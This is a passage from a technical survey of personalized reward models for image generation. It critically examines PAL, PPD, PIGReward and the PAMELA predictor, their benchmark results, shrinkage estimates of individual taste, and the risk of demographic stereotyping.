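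PAL handles a new user as LoRe does, by fitting only that person's $K$ weights to a few of their choices. The weights add up to 1, so only $K-1$ of them need to be estimated. For someone who hasn't made any choices yet, PAL can use the average of the existing users' weights.

The developer has to choose $K$, the number of prototypes. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 users of three types who chose between points on a plane. With one prototype, PAL placed it near the centre of the three types and predicted 72% of new choices. With two, it placed one close to a real type and the other about halfway between the remaining two, and accuracy rose to 84%. With three, it found all the types and reached 91%. Nobody knows the right number for real people, but a developer can compare several values on held-out votes. Chen and colleagues warn in their 2024 preprint that modelling diverse tastes can reduce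 accuracy when each user has given too few votes, so more prototypes aren't always better.

### How many comparisons each person must make

The main theoretical result is that, with enough users, the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes and not with the dimension of the space. Let $D$ be that dimension, $N$ the number of users and $m$ the number of comparisons per user. The excess error is the amount by which the fitted model does worse on new pairs than the best possible model with $K$ prototypes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Chen and colleagues prove that it is at most about

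$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD + KN}{Nm}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{D^2 + KD}{N} + K\right)}$$

The shared distance has about $D^2$ parameters and the prototypes have $KD$. Comparisons from all $N$ users help estimate these, so each user needs to contribute only a few comparisons towards them once $N$ is at least of the order of $D^2$. That leaves each person's own $K$ weights to learn, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{K/m}$. Each person then needs $\tilde O(K)$ comparisons, where the tilde means that logarithms are left out. An earlier result for separate ideal points without prototypes gives $\tilde O(D)$. With five prototypes and 768 dimensions, the requirement grows in proportion to 5 instead of 768, although this doesn't mean that five comparisons are enough.

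For a new user, the bound has two parts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

The newcomer's votes reduce only the second part. If earlier users gave too little data for PAL to learn a good space and good prototypes, no number of votes from the newcomer will make up for it.

The proof makes several assumptions that image data don't meet. It covers PAL-A with a linear $f$, whereas the image experiments used two-layer networks and mostly PAL-B. It assumes the two items in every comparison are independent random points spread evenly over a sphere, but images made for one prompt tend to resemble each other. It also requires fewer prototypes than users or dimensions, limits on the fitted numbers and the loss, and a training procedure that finds the best fit.

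The condition on the number of users is also demanding. One of the text experiments uses an encoder with 768 output dimensions, which makes $D^2$ about 590,000. With the roughly 4,200 users in the first version of Pick-a-Pic, each person's share of the common term, $D^2/N$, would be about 140, far more than any plausible $K$. The theorem gives an upper limit, so PAL may need much less data in practice. In simulations that fitted its assumptions better, new users reached about the same accuracy as existing ones after 40 comparisons. Still, the theorem is more useful for explaining why prototypes save data than for deciding how many votes to collect.

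### The Pick-a-Pic result uses one prototype

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, which has two versions. The second extends the first, and 58% of its 18,391 test pairs without ties also appear in the first version's training or validation data. PickScore was trained on the first version, so the fair comparison uses only the other 7,804 pairs. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

| Model | Trained on | Size | First version's test set | Second version, no overlap | Second version, overlapping pairs |
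|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | no votes | 986 million | 59.2% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | first version | 986 million | 71.9% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| PAL-B | first version | 6.3 million | 71.1% | 70.0% | 79.3% |
| PAL-B | second version | 6.3 million | – | 70.5% | 68.7% |

Size is the number of adjustable parameters. PAL's count excludes the parameters of CLIP-H, which PAL uses as a fixed encoder, because training doesn't change them. Training PAL used one consumer graphics card, and training PickScore used eight data-centre cards.

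On the pairs without overlap, PAL's best version beat PickScore by 2.5 points. With 7,804 pairs, each figure has a random error of about half a point, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. About half a point of the lead came from training on more data. However, PickScore was slightly ahead on the first version's test set.

The overlapping pairs show how much a scorer can gain from training on the test pairs. The PAL model trained on the first version scored 9 points higher on them than on the other pairs, although CLIP-H, which was not trained on any votes, scored lower on them.

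None of PAL's lead comes from modelling differences between people. For Pick-a-Pic, Chen and colleagues set $K = 1$, so each person's only weight is 1, $z_u(c)$ is the same for everyone, and PAL becomes a population reward. They cite the result partly as evidence that PAL captures diverse preferences, which a model with one prototype can't do. PAL may lead because it overfits less than PickScore. It trains small networks on a fixed encoder, while PickScore fine-tuned much of its encoder. PAL's training also switched off half of the network's units at random to limit overfitting. No experiment separates the effects of these two differences.

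The success of a single prototype shows only that a shared score can improve on PickScore, though Chen and colleagues take it as a sign that collection rules hide differences in taste. They don't report comparing one prototype with two or more on the same pairs, which would be necessary to find out whether Pick-a-Pic's users have one taste. The personal weights in *Personalize at Test Time* did add 7.6 points on Pick-a-Pic, but repeated prompts may account for part of that gain.

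They also count 12,487 pairs in Pick-a-Pic's training data that were labelled by different users, whose labels conflicted on only 701, which is 94% agreement. This figure is probably a poor guide to how often people agree on images in general, and so weak evidence of a shared taste. Pairs that two users both judged are unusual in Pick-a-Pic, and some may be duplicate records. If two users agreed 94% of the time on ordinary pairs, a good population reward could be right about 97% of the time, but the best ones reach about 70%. Kirstain and colleagues' experts also agreed with users far less than 94% of the time.

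### Pick-a-Filter and other artificial splits

To test more than one prototype on images, Chen and colleagues created an artificial disagreement. They divided 234 active Pick-a-Pic users into two groups of 117, without regard to their tastes, and assigned one group a preference for blue-tinted images and the other a preference for red-tinted ones. In half of the altered pairs, they added a filter in the group's assigned colour to the image the user had chosen. In the other half, they added a filter to the rejected image, presumably in the other colour. A model therefore couldn't succeed by always picking the filtered image.

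With every pair altered, PAL-B predicted 95.2% of choices in this dataset, called Pick-a-Filter, and a single reward predicted 75.4%. A blue tint marks the winner for voters in the blue group and the loser for voters in the red group, so a single reward, which doesn't take the voter into account, has to rely mostly on the rest of the picture. Once the voter's group is known, the colour alone is enough to predict the choice on every pair.

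The result shows that the training procedure works. PAL received no labels for which users belonged together, but it recovered the groups from their votes well enough to predict almost every choice. The result also shows how much worse a single reward can do when opposite tastes are common and strong.

Pick-a-Filter can't show that real users divide into groups this way. The experimenters chose the number of groups, made the difference easy to see and allowed no exceptions. Real tastes overlap, and a preference for blue may hold for seascapes but not for portraits. Pick-a-Filter also doesn't test whether preferences peak at an ideal point, because none of its users prefers a moderate tint to a strong one. A positive weight on warmth would describe one group and a negative weight the other. The reported experiments trained and tested on the same users, so they don't show how well PAL infers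 a new person's tastes from a few image choices.

Text experiments suggest that results for artificial tastes could differ greatly from results for real ones. In one experiment, researchers assigned each user a preference for either longer or shorter summaries of Reddit posts. PAL-B's accuracy rose from 60% with one prototype to 93% with two, and ten votes per new user were enough for 92%. In the 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues used an earlier version of the Reddit data, apparently with the workers' own votes, and measured 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Those workers had followed a rubric, and the experiment used PAL-A with a different encoder, so this is only weak evidence against stable differences in taste. Still, the large gains came from data in which the researchers had assigned the differences.

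All these figures measure how well PAL predicts choices. Chen and colleagues don't report generating images with its rewards, and better prediction may not lead to better output. For personalized language models, *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found on three datasets that accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing between reward models.

### People outside the prototypes' range

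Because the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, a person's ideal point always lies between the prototypes. With two prototypes it is on the line that joins them, and with three it is inside the triangle they form. This helps when someone has given few votes, since a couple of odd choices can't send the estimate far away. But PAL poorly represents people whose tastes fall outside that range, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

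Suppose the prototypes have ideal saturations of 0.5 and 2.5, as before, and a new user, Farah, has an ideal of −0.5. She likes images even more muted than the most muted one available, and she picks the muted image over the moderate one 88% of the time. PAL can place her no closer than 0.5, exactly halfway between those two images, so it predicts 50%. Unlike errors from shrinkage, this one doesn't fade with more data. The prediction for Farah stays at 50% even after a thousand votes, because only her weights can change.

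A person's taste can also vary in a direction that the prototypes don't cover. If all the prototypes have the same ideal level of realism, every blend of them does too, so PAL can't represent someone who wants less.

More prototypes would let the model represent a wider range of tastes, but each one adds a weight to estimate for every person. Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes over time as new kinds of users arrive, but leave this for future work. Until then, people with rare tastes are probably the most likely to be poorly represented, because training places the prototypes where they reduce the total loss, and a taste that appears in few votes contributes little to it. In the simulations where people's tastes were blends of three prototypes, a model with only two placed them near two of the real ones and had none near the third.

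## Inferring taste from example choices and user profiles

PAL represents Farah badly because it can adjust only her weights on prototypes that other people's votes have already fixed. Another approach has no personal weights to fit. A network takes the user's past choices, or a description of the user, as an extra input next to the prompt and the image:

$$r_u(x,c) = r(x, c, H_u)$$

Here $H_u$ is the user's history, for example four prompts, each with the image the user picked and the one they rejected. During training, the network gets many people's histories and learns to predict their other choices. A new user then only has to supply a history.

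A network with broad knowledge of pictures might learn more from four choices than a regression can. If someone twice picks a charcoal drawing over a glossy render, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) could infer a taste for handmade textures, even if no developer had listed that as a dimension.

The drawback is that the network can ignore the user's history $H_u$, which would make it a population reward. With fitted weights, as in *Personalize at Test Time*, more votes move the predictions towards that person's choices. One way to test whether the network uses the history is to swap in another user's and see whether accuracy falls, as Eldagla and colleagues did with fitted weights.

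### PPD turns four pairs into an embedding

PPD, the system that Dang and colleagues built, feeds the history directly into an image generator, without a separate reward model.

1. LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, receives four of a user's pairs with their prompts. Its instructions are to describe each image, explain how the two images in a pair differ, and summarise the differences between preferred and rejected images in a short profile of the user.
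2. PPD takes the model's internal state at the last word of that profile. This list of numbers is the user's embedding, $h_u$.
3. The researchers add layers to the generator Stable Cascade that let it use $h_u$ alongside the prompt, much like the IP-Adapter in PIPE.
4. They train only these new layers on Pick-a-Pic, with Diffusion-DPO. For a random share of the examples, they replace $h_u$ with zeros, so the generator also learns to work without a user.
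5. For a new user, steps 1 and 2 produce an embedding from four pairs, and the generator needs no further training.

An ID number would have been a simpler input, but the generator couldn't use one that wasn't in its training data. Dang and colleagues also distrust survey answers, because people may describe their tastes inaccurately or in whatever way seems socially desirable.

The loss in step 4 uses $e_\theta$, the generator's squared error when it predicts the noise that someone has added to an image. A low error means, roughly, that the generator is likely to produce such an image. With $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the original generator's error and $\kappa$ for a positive constant, the loss for one comparison is

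$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\kappa\big[\,e_\theta(x_w,c,h_u) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w,c)\;-\;\big(e_\theta(x_l,c,h_u) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l,c)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Training therefore reduces the error on the chosen image relative to the error on the rejected one. If it succeeds perfectly, the generator produces images with probability

$$p(x \mid c, h_u) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{\,r_u(x,c)/\beta}$$

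This is the usual fine-tuning solution with a separate reward for each user. In the 60/40 example, if the original generator makes warm images half the time and $\beta = 1$, members of group A would get 90% warm images and members of group B 10%, whereas a shared reward would give everyone 58%.

Dang and colleagues first tested the generator on three artificial "users" whose votes came from CLIP, an aesthetic predictor and HPS v2 respectively. Scored by each user's own reward, PPD's images beat those of a generator fine-tuned on pooled votes in 56%, 87% and 80% of comparisons. Blending two users' inputs, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, moved the scores smoothly between the two. One generator can therefore serve several rewards, but this test couldn't show whether PPD can infer a taste from examples, because the input stated exactly which reward to follow.

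The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of 300 real users an embedding came from. The right user was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pick-a-Pic's users write their own prompts and the prompts are part of the input. The classifier could recognise someone who always asks for dragons without learning which kind of dragon they like.

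### PPD's win rate and its judge

According to the paper's abstract, PPD's images won 76% of comparisons with Stable Cascade's for new users who had given four examples. In the detailed results, the figure is 78% for 192 unseen users, 83% for 277 seen users and 81% for everyone. Each user contributed one prompt, so the 78% has a random error of about three points and its difference from the abstract's 76% hardly matters.

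GPT-4o (or the smaller GPT-4o-mini, according to the supplement) chose the winners. It received the user's four pairs and then the two new images. The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the new images, and discarded it if the answer changed. On pairs that real users had judged, the model matched 83% of the users' choices.

The task was much harder in other studies. In *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ten human experts 200 cases from Pick-a-Pic, with examples of what each user had liked and disliked. Claude identified the user's choice 48% of the time, and the experts did so 58% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o, also given examples, was right 47% of the time on Pick-a-Pic.

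Discarding inconsistent answers probably explains part of the difference, since it removes the pairs on which the judge was unsure. If GPT-4o had contradicted itself on half of all pairs, and those were scored as 50% correct, its 83% accuracy on the remaining pairs would become about 67% overall. PickScore was right on only 58% of pairs in Mo and colleagues' main test, so their pairs may also have been unusually hard.

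A bigger problem is that Dang and colleagues compared PPD with the original Stable Cascade, which hadn't been fine-tuned on the thousands of other people's votes that PPD learned from. Fine-tuning on those votes without any user information would probably have produced better images too, so the judge may have preferred PPD's images for their general quality rather than their fit to the user. Population scorers predict about 70% of Pick-a-Pic choices correctly, so a judge can do fairly well without learning anything from the four examples. For real users, the paper's only comparison between PPD and a generator fine-tuned on pooled votes is a set of sample pictures.

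PPD also works with an embedding of zeros, so a fairer test could have compared its personalized images with unpersonalized ones from the same fine-tuned generator. It could also have compared them with images made from another user's embedding. The 58.5% win rate in the reproduction for *Personalize at Test Time* is well below 81%, but that test used a different judge, and other changes may have contributed.

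### Learned preference tokens

Mo and colleagues also use a history, but they train a model to predict choices instead of to generate images. Their model starts from the vision-language model IDEFICS2. It takes eight past examples and a candidate image, and returns a "like" score and a "dislike" score. One part of the loss applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the "like" scores of a liked and a disliked image, and another applies it in reverse to their "dislike" scores.

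The new element is a set of ten preference tokens, which are lists of numbers learned in training and shared by all users. The model's attention mechanism sets the weight of each token for each user. The tokens have a similar role to PAL's prototypes, but the network computes a person's mixture from their history, whereas PAL fits the mixture. Mo and colleagues assume that users fall into groups with similar tastes, and expect members of a group to draw on the same tokens.

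On 70 users from Pick-a-Pic, the model predicted 61.7% of choices, compared with 57.7% for PickScore trained on the same data. Little of this gain comes from the tokens. In a harder test with one liked image among four, where guessing gives 25%, the model was right 35.7% of the time without tokens and 37.5% with them. Using 5 or 20 tokens instead of 10 changed pairwise accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The model's lead over the ten experts, 60.5% to 57.6%, is also too small to be reliable with 200 cases.

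### PIGReward writes reasons and criteria

An embedding is hard for a person to check. PIGReward (Lee et al., ECCV 2026) instead describes the user in words, and it judges a pair of images in three steps.

1. A first network, the preference reasoner, takes each of the user's past pairs and writes a reason why they might have preferred the chosen image.
2. A second network takes all of these reasons, together with the new prompt and the two new images, and derives criteria for this user.
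3. It gives both images a score on each criterion and adds up the scores. The image with the higher total wins.

Lee and colleagues give an example with their published model:

| Criterion | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 8 | 6 |
| Lighting | 6 | 8 |
| Detail | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 21 |

These criteria would suit almost anybody, and each counts equally. A person's taste has to be reflected in both the choice of criteria and the scores. For someone who likes gloomy pictures, the network must give dim lighting a high score, and choosing "lighting" as a criterion doesn't ensure that.

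Both networks start from the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2-VL. To train the reasoner, the researchers had it argue for the image a Pick-a-Pic user chose and then for the rejected one. They then used DPO to make the first kind of argument more likely. For the second network, GPT-4o wrote worked examples with criteria, scores and totals. The researchers kept about 4,000 that had the right format, correct sums and the user's chosen image as the winner.

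The written reasons make the verdict easier to inspect, but they may be wrong. Two pictures of a castle usually differ in many ways, so if a user picked one for its sky, a reason based on its stonework would fit the choice equally well. Only a pattern across several choices can distinguish the two explanations, but the reasoner explains each choice separately. The second network therefore has to find the pattern among reasons that may each concern the wrong feature.

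### PIGReward's results and the size of the test

Lee and colleagues tested PIGReward on their own set of rankings, PIGBench, and on three other datasets, including Pick-a-Pic. The table gives pairwise accuracy for PIGBench and Pick-a-Pic. UnifiedReward is a general vision-language judge, and its "Think" version generates written reasoning before its answer.

| Judge | Gets the user's past choices | PIGBench | Pick-a-Pic |
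|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | No | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| UnifiedReward | No | 67.9% | 48.5% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | No | 66.0% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 64.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, untrained | Yes | 54.7% | 61.5% |
| PIGReward | Yes | 84.9% | 63.8% |

PIGReward's result on PIGBench is impressive, but it seems to rest on only 53 pairs, since all six percentages in that column fit a test of that size. PIGReward's 84.91% would be 45 out of 53, and UnifiedReward's 67.92% would be 36. With so few pairs, PIGReward's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 73% to 92%. It is probably better than UnifiedReward on this kind of data, but a lead of nine pairs is too small to tell by how much. PIGBench also selects divisive images, which gives a personalized judge an advantage it wouldn't have on ordinary images.

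PickScore's figures need explaining, since other researchers measured 68% to 72% for it on Pick-a-Pic. On PIGBench, the reason is probably the treatment of ties. Lee and colleagues report a second accuracy without ties, which for PickScore is only 17%. Both figures fit a count of 9 right, 7 wrong and 37 ties, if each tie earns half a point:

$$\frac{9 + 37/2}{53} = 51.9\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{9}{53} = 17.0\%$$

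PickScore gives images decimal scores that are almost never exactly equal, so 37 ties would mean that the researchers counted small differences as ties. Picking the image with the higher score would have given a more useful baseline. HPS v2 has an even stranger result on Pick-a-Pic, scoring 50.1% on the first measure and 6.7% on the second. Under the same rule, it would have tied on 87% of the pairs. If it had instead chosen the wrong image 93% of the time, reversing its choices would make them right 93% of the time.

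This doesn't explain PickScore's result on Pick-a-Pic, where accuracy is higher without ties (54.3%) than with them (51.0%). Adding half a point for a tie could never lower a total. Perhaps Lee and colleagues drew pairs that were unusually hard for a population reward, or handled the users' own ties differently on that dataset. Either way, the table is poor evidence that PIGReward beats PickScore on Pick-a-Pic. PIGReward's 63.8% is lower than PickScore has reached on other pairs from the same dataset.

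The comparison with Qwen2-VL avoids this problem because both judges had the same examples and the same starting network. On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward's training and reasoning together added 2.2 points. Making the untrained networks follow PIGReward's steps reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 48.9%, so much of what training added on this dataset only made up for that loss. On PIGBench, the same untrained procedure scored 56.9%, and training raised it to 84.9%.

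This contrast may come from the images. PIGBench's four images per prompt differ clearly in style and content, which are easy to describe in words. The two images in a Pick-a-Pic pair usually come from the same unmodified user prompt, and they may differ only in how well a hand is drawn. Accuracy rose steadily as Lee and colleagues increased the number of past choices from one to eight, which suggests that the history does help.

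They also used PIGReward to train a network that rewrites a user's prompts. The people who had made the PIGBench rankings judged the resulting images themselves, which is better evidence than scores from another model. These users preferred the images to those made from the original prompts and from a general rewriter's prompts.

*PreferThinker* (2025) is similar, but it first predicts a single profile of the user's preferences from their reference images and then scores new images against it. Its profiles follow a common format, so the network can learn from many users how to fill one in. UnifiedReward-Flex (2026) also chooses new criteria for each judgement, but it derives them from the prompt and the images. A portrait might get criteria about skin and expression, while a landscape gets others. Its developers call the model personalized, but it is a population reward because two people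 who submit the same pair get the same verdict.

### The PAMELA predictor

Maerten and colleagues combine examples with a description of the person. Their predictor estimates the rating that a user would give to an image, from five inputs:

- the image, as encoded by SigLIP2, an image-text encoder
- the prompt, encoded in the same way
- a short text about the image's content, style and mood
- a short text about the user, with details such as age, gender, education and experience with art
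- a user embedding, which the network learns separately for each person in the training data

A small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, combines these inputs into one predicted rating. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Besides the PAMELA ratings, the training data includes two older collections in which about 25 people rated each artwork or photograph.

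An unseen user has no learned embedding, so the predictor borrows one. It takes 15 images that the person has rated and averages their encodings $v_i$, with the ratings $r_{ui}$ as weights:

$$p_u = \frac{\sum_i r_{ui}\, v_i}{\sum_i r_{ui}}$$

It then finds the five training users whose averages are most similar to the new user's and blends their embeddings. PAL also models a new user's taste as a mixture of known tastes, but here the known tastes are those of real people.

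Because this formula only counts ratings upwards from zero, an image that someone disliked and rated 40 still has half the influence of one they liked and rated 80. The average therefore depends heavily on which 15 images the person happened to see. Subtracting the person's mean rating first would make disliked images push the average away from them. Maerten and colleagues found that changing how sharply the blend favours the closest users made almost no difference, which would make sense if all five averages were about equally close.

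### Similar training images or personal taste?

The predictor's small lead over HPSv3 in pairwise accuracy, 66.3% to 64.3% on 27 unseen users, may come from its training data rather than from information about the user. The predictor was trained on 50,000 PAMELA ratings, while HPSv3 was not trained on PAMELA at all. The predictor's training images also came from the same two generators as the test images, and the raters had followed the same instructions. A population reward trained on those ratings would be a fairer comparison.

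An experiment in the paper's appendix nearly provides one. Maerten and colleagues retrained the predictor several times, each without some of its inputs. The accuracies below are averages over PAMELA and the two older collections, so they are higher than the 66.3%.

| Version | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without the text about the user | 73.8% | 70.3% |
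| Without the text about the image | 73.3% | 68.7% |
| Without the user embedding | 71.2% | 71.9% |

For seen users, the embedding added two points of accuracy. These people had rated hundreds of images, and the network had learned something about their individual tastes. For unseen users, removing the embedding raised accuracy by 1.3 points, so borrowing information from similar people made the predictions worse. The most useful of these inputs for unseen users was the text about the image, which doesn't depend on the user.

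The two-point lead over HPSv3 therefore probably comes more from training on similar images and ratings than from personalization. The result on PAMELA alone could differ from the averages, but concluding that personalization helps there would require evidence.

The 66.3% is probably also a little high, because Maerten and colleagues tried various numbers of example images and similar users and reported the combination that scored best on the test set. Other combinations scored between 63.7% and 66.2%. Accuracy was about 64% with five example images, slightly below HPSv3's, and about 65% with 25. More examples shouldn't make it harder to recognise a person's taste, so some of the variation is likely due to chance.

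Ignoring near-ties raised HPSv3's accuracy almost as much as the personalized predictor's. So even where people have clear preferences, a shared score predicts most of what a personalized one does.

### Pairs on which people conflict

Overall accuracy measures personalization only roughly because people agree on many pairs. Maerten and colleagues also tested the predictor on image pairs where users disagreed. It correctly predicted 61.4% of the choices by seen users and 55.2% of those by unseen users.

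A population reward gets exactly 50% on a conflict between two people, since it ranks the images in the same order for both and must be right about one of them. A personalized model can do better only by giving the two people different rankings. It may then be right about both or wrong about both. If these happen in shares $a$ and $b$ of all conflicts, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

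For seen users, $a - b$ is about 23%, so the predictor correctly told people apart much more often than it mixed them up. For unseen users, it is about 10%. Training on similar images can't explain this, because improving a score shared by all users would leave accuracy at 50%.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the predictor has learned about individuals. The figures would probably be higher if raters were perfectly consistent, since some apparent conflicts come from slightly careless use of the slider. The result for newcomers is based on 13,000 choices, but it is less certain than that number suggests because the choices all come from a few people who appear in many pairs.

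The predictor can also do better than chance on conflicts even if the borrowed embedding lowers its overall accuracy. Changing someone's predicted ranking helps when their taste is unusual but hurts on pairs where they would have agreed with the majority. The text about the user may also have contributed to the 55.2%. Repeating the test without the embedding would show which input was responsible.

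### Images tuned to the viewer

Maerten and colleagues personalized images by changing the prompt and leaving the generator as it was. A language model wrote 20 variations of the prompt, FLUX.2 made an image from each, and the predictor was used to select the image with the highest predicted rating for a particular user. That image's prompt was the starting point for the next round, up to a limit of five rounds. They also ran the process with HPSv3 and Q-Align in place of the predictor. Both give an image the same score for every viewer.

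The study with six of PAMELA's raters also included the images tuned with HPSv3 and Q-Align, and the full results were:

| Images tuned to | Elo score | Chance of winning against the untouched image |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Another participant | 1038 | 53% |
| Nobody (untouched) | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

The first two rows use the same predictor, generator and procedure and differ only in the user, so comparing them amounts to swapping user histories, the check that PPD and PIGReward lack. The 27-point gap means that a viewer would prefer the image tuned to them over one tuned to somebody else about 54% of the time, which is a real but small advantage.

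The gap to HPSv3 is much larger. Images tuned to another participant scored 79 points higher than those tuned with HPSv3, equivalent to a 61% win rate. This advantage can't come from matching the viewer's taste. The predictor probably guides FLUX.2 better because it learned from ratings of FLUX.2's images. Maerten and colleagues report that HPSv3 and Q-Align steered the images towards an oversaturated "AI look", while their own predictor changed the lighting, camera angle and viewpoint. A population reward trained on PAMELA might have produced much of the same improvement.

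The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling comparisons, so they reflect how precisely the study measured its six participants but not how much the results might vary with six other people. All six were also in the training data, so the study doesn't show how well 15 ratings would work for a new user.

The researchers also repeated the prompt search for three users to check whether the results were consistent. For one user, both runs led to low-angle shots with vibrant colours, and for another, both led to warm, golden light. So the predictor's estimates of each user's taste are stable, although they can still be wrong. Rewarding taste can also evidently alter what the user asked for. Both runs for the first user turned a prompt about plants on concrete walls into a city street, despite instructions to keep the subject unchanged.

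### Demographic averages and stereotypes

The same predictor can also estimate a group's taste. Maerten and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all users who fitted a profile, such as an age range, added the matching text about the user, and searched for prompts that this imaginary person would like. For younger people, this led to more saturated images.

There are two reasons to be careful with the finding about saturation. First, the average covers only the 156 raters in the training data, so an age group might have only a few dozen people. Second, a group's average embedding doesn't necessarily give its average rating. The network is nonlinear, so its prediction for the midpoint between two people's embeddings can differ from the average of their two predictions. If half of a group loves neon colours and half loves pencil sketches, the average embedding may represent a taste that nobody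 in the group has.

A system can predict a group's average taste correctly and still serve individuals badly. Suppose that 60% of younger users and 45% of older ones prefer the more saturated of two images. Guessing from age alone would then be right for 60% of younger users and 55% of older ones. But a system that keeps the highest-scoring image would show saturated images to every younger user, including the 40% who prefer less saturated ones. This turns a slight tendency into a rule for the whole group, just as a 58% vote for warm images can lead to only warm outputs.

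The consequences could be worse with gender and nationality. A predictor might learn that women in its training data rated soft, pastel pictures a little higher, and then give such pictures to every woman who asks for an office or a bicycle. The user sees only the result, so she may not realise that her gender affected it. Learning from her later choices may not correct this, because she can only choose among the images the system offers.

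Demographic details are easiest to defend as a first guess about someone who hasn't made any choices yet, provided that the person's own choices soon outweigh them. Shrinkage toward a group's average automatically gives those choices more weight as they accumulate. The PAMELA predictor has no such rule, and it uses the text about the user in the same way however many images the person has rated.

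The text about the user also adds little accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for unseen users and raised it by 0.7 points for seen users. Maerten and colleagues suspect that demographics matter more when there is no user embedding, which might explain why the version without one did best for unseen users. They didn't test a version without either input, so the improvement could equally come from removing a misleading embedding. Unless such a test shows a clear benefit from demographics, a developer who already has 15 ratings from someone has little reason to ask for their gender or age.

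## When a reward should vary by person

The PAMELA predictor was more accurate for new users when it did not use an embedding borrowed from similar people. With little data, a personal estimate can easily be further from someone's real taste than the population average is. A developer therefore has to consider how much people's tastes differ and how well a few choices reveal each person's taste. Once personal weights are known, how to use them depends on who will see the image.

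### Real differences and estimation error

Let $t^2$ be the variance across people in the true value of one preference weight, such as the weight on warmth. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the error in estimating one person's weight from one comparison. With $n$ independent comparisons, the error variance falls to $s^2/n$.

If a developer gives everyone the population's weight, the average squared error is $t^2$. If the developer relies only on each person's own choices, the error is $s^2/n$. Personal weights are therefore better once each person has made more than $s^2/t^2$ comparisons.

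Shrinkage combines the two and does better than either. If $G$ is the population's weight and $\bar w_u$ is the estimate from the person's own choices, the best weighted average of the two is

$$\hat w_u = G + \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n}\,(\bar w_u - G)$$

The fraction is how much of a person's apparent deviation the developer should believe. One vote is very noisy. If two images differ by one unit of warmth and the voter finds them about equally good, $s^2$ is roughly 4 under the Bradley-Terry model. The table gives the fraction for two populations, in which people's true weights have standard deviations of 1 and 0.25.

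| Comparisons | People differ a lot ($t = 1$) | People differ little ($t = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

A person's own choices become as good a guide as the population's average after four comparisons when people differ a lot, and after 64 when they differ little. A new user has made no comparisons ($n = 0$), so the best guess is the population's weight. A more sophisticated network can't improve on that guess unless it has other information about the person.

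The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but forty votes on castles in one evening may all reflect the same project. Suppose a person's weight also shifts from session to session, with variance $q^2$. With votes from $m$ sessions, the fraction becomes

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2 + q^2/m + s^2/n}$$

If $q^2$ equals $t^2$ and all the votes come from one session, the fraction can't exceed one half, however many votes there are. A few choices on each of several days are then more useful than many choices in one evening.

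A group's average can replace the population's as the starting point. Suppose $t = 1$, with 10% of the variance between groups and 90% within them. For a new user, knowing the group's average reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0.9. After four comparisons, the error is 0.47 with the group label and 0.50 without it. After 16, it is about 0.20 either way, so the label helps very little by then. The share of variance between groups may be even smaller than 10%, since nearly all of the variation in DIVE's harm ratings was within broad groups.

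The same reasoning applies to choosing the number of dimensions. Suppose the variance of 1 is spread evenly over 5 dimensions, and image pairs differ by about one unit on each. Unshrunk personal weights then beat the population's after 20 comparisons, but with 50 dimensions they need 200. Shrinkage reduces the harm from extra dimensions, but a developer with a dozen choices per person should probably start with a few weights or prototypes.

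A developer can estimate both $t^2$ and $s^2$ from repeated votes by the same people. PAT had more choices from each user than PAMELA's predictor did, and its measured gain was larger. This is consistent with the formula, but both gains have other possible explanations.

### One viewer or many

A phone background can follow its owner's weights, because nobody else has to look at it. A mural, a poster or the default output of a base generator has to serve many people. Even if we knew everyone's weights perfectly, and so how much each person likes an image, we would still have to decide whose preferences should count when they conflict.

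*The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on generating pictures of public space, gives an example of a shared image. Community members defined several criteria and compared images on them, with a neutral option, and the project used their choices to fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL. The training method requires one winner per pair, so the project had to reduce the separate criteria to a single label. Doing so meant deciding how to combine people's judgements, although it looked like data preparation.

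People who disagree can sometimes split into groups, each with its own AI system. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare this to diners who disagree about a restaurant and go to two different ones. They warn that separate AI systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that a national government may need one system for all its citizens. Some images also have to serve a whole group, such as a mural in a city.

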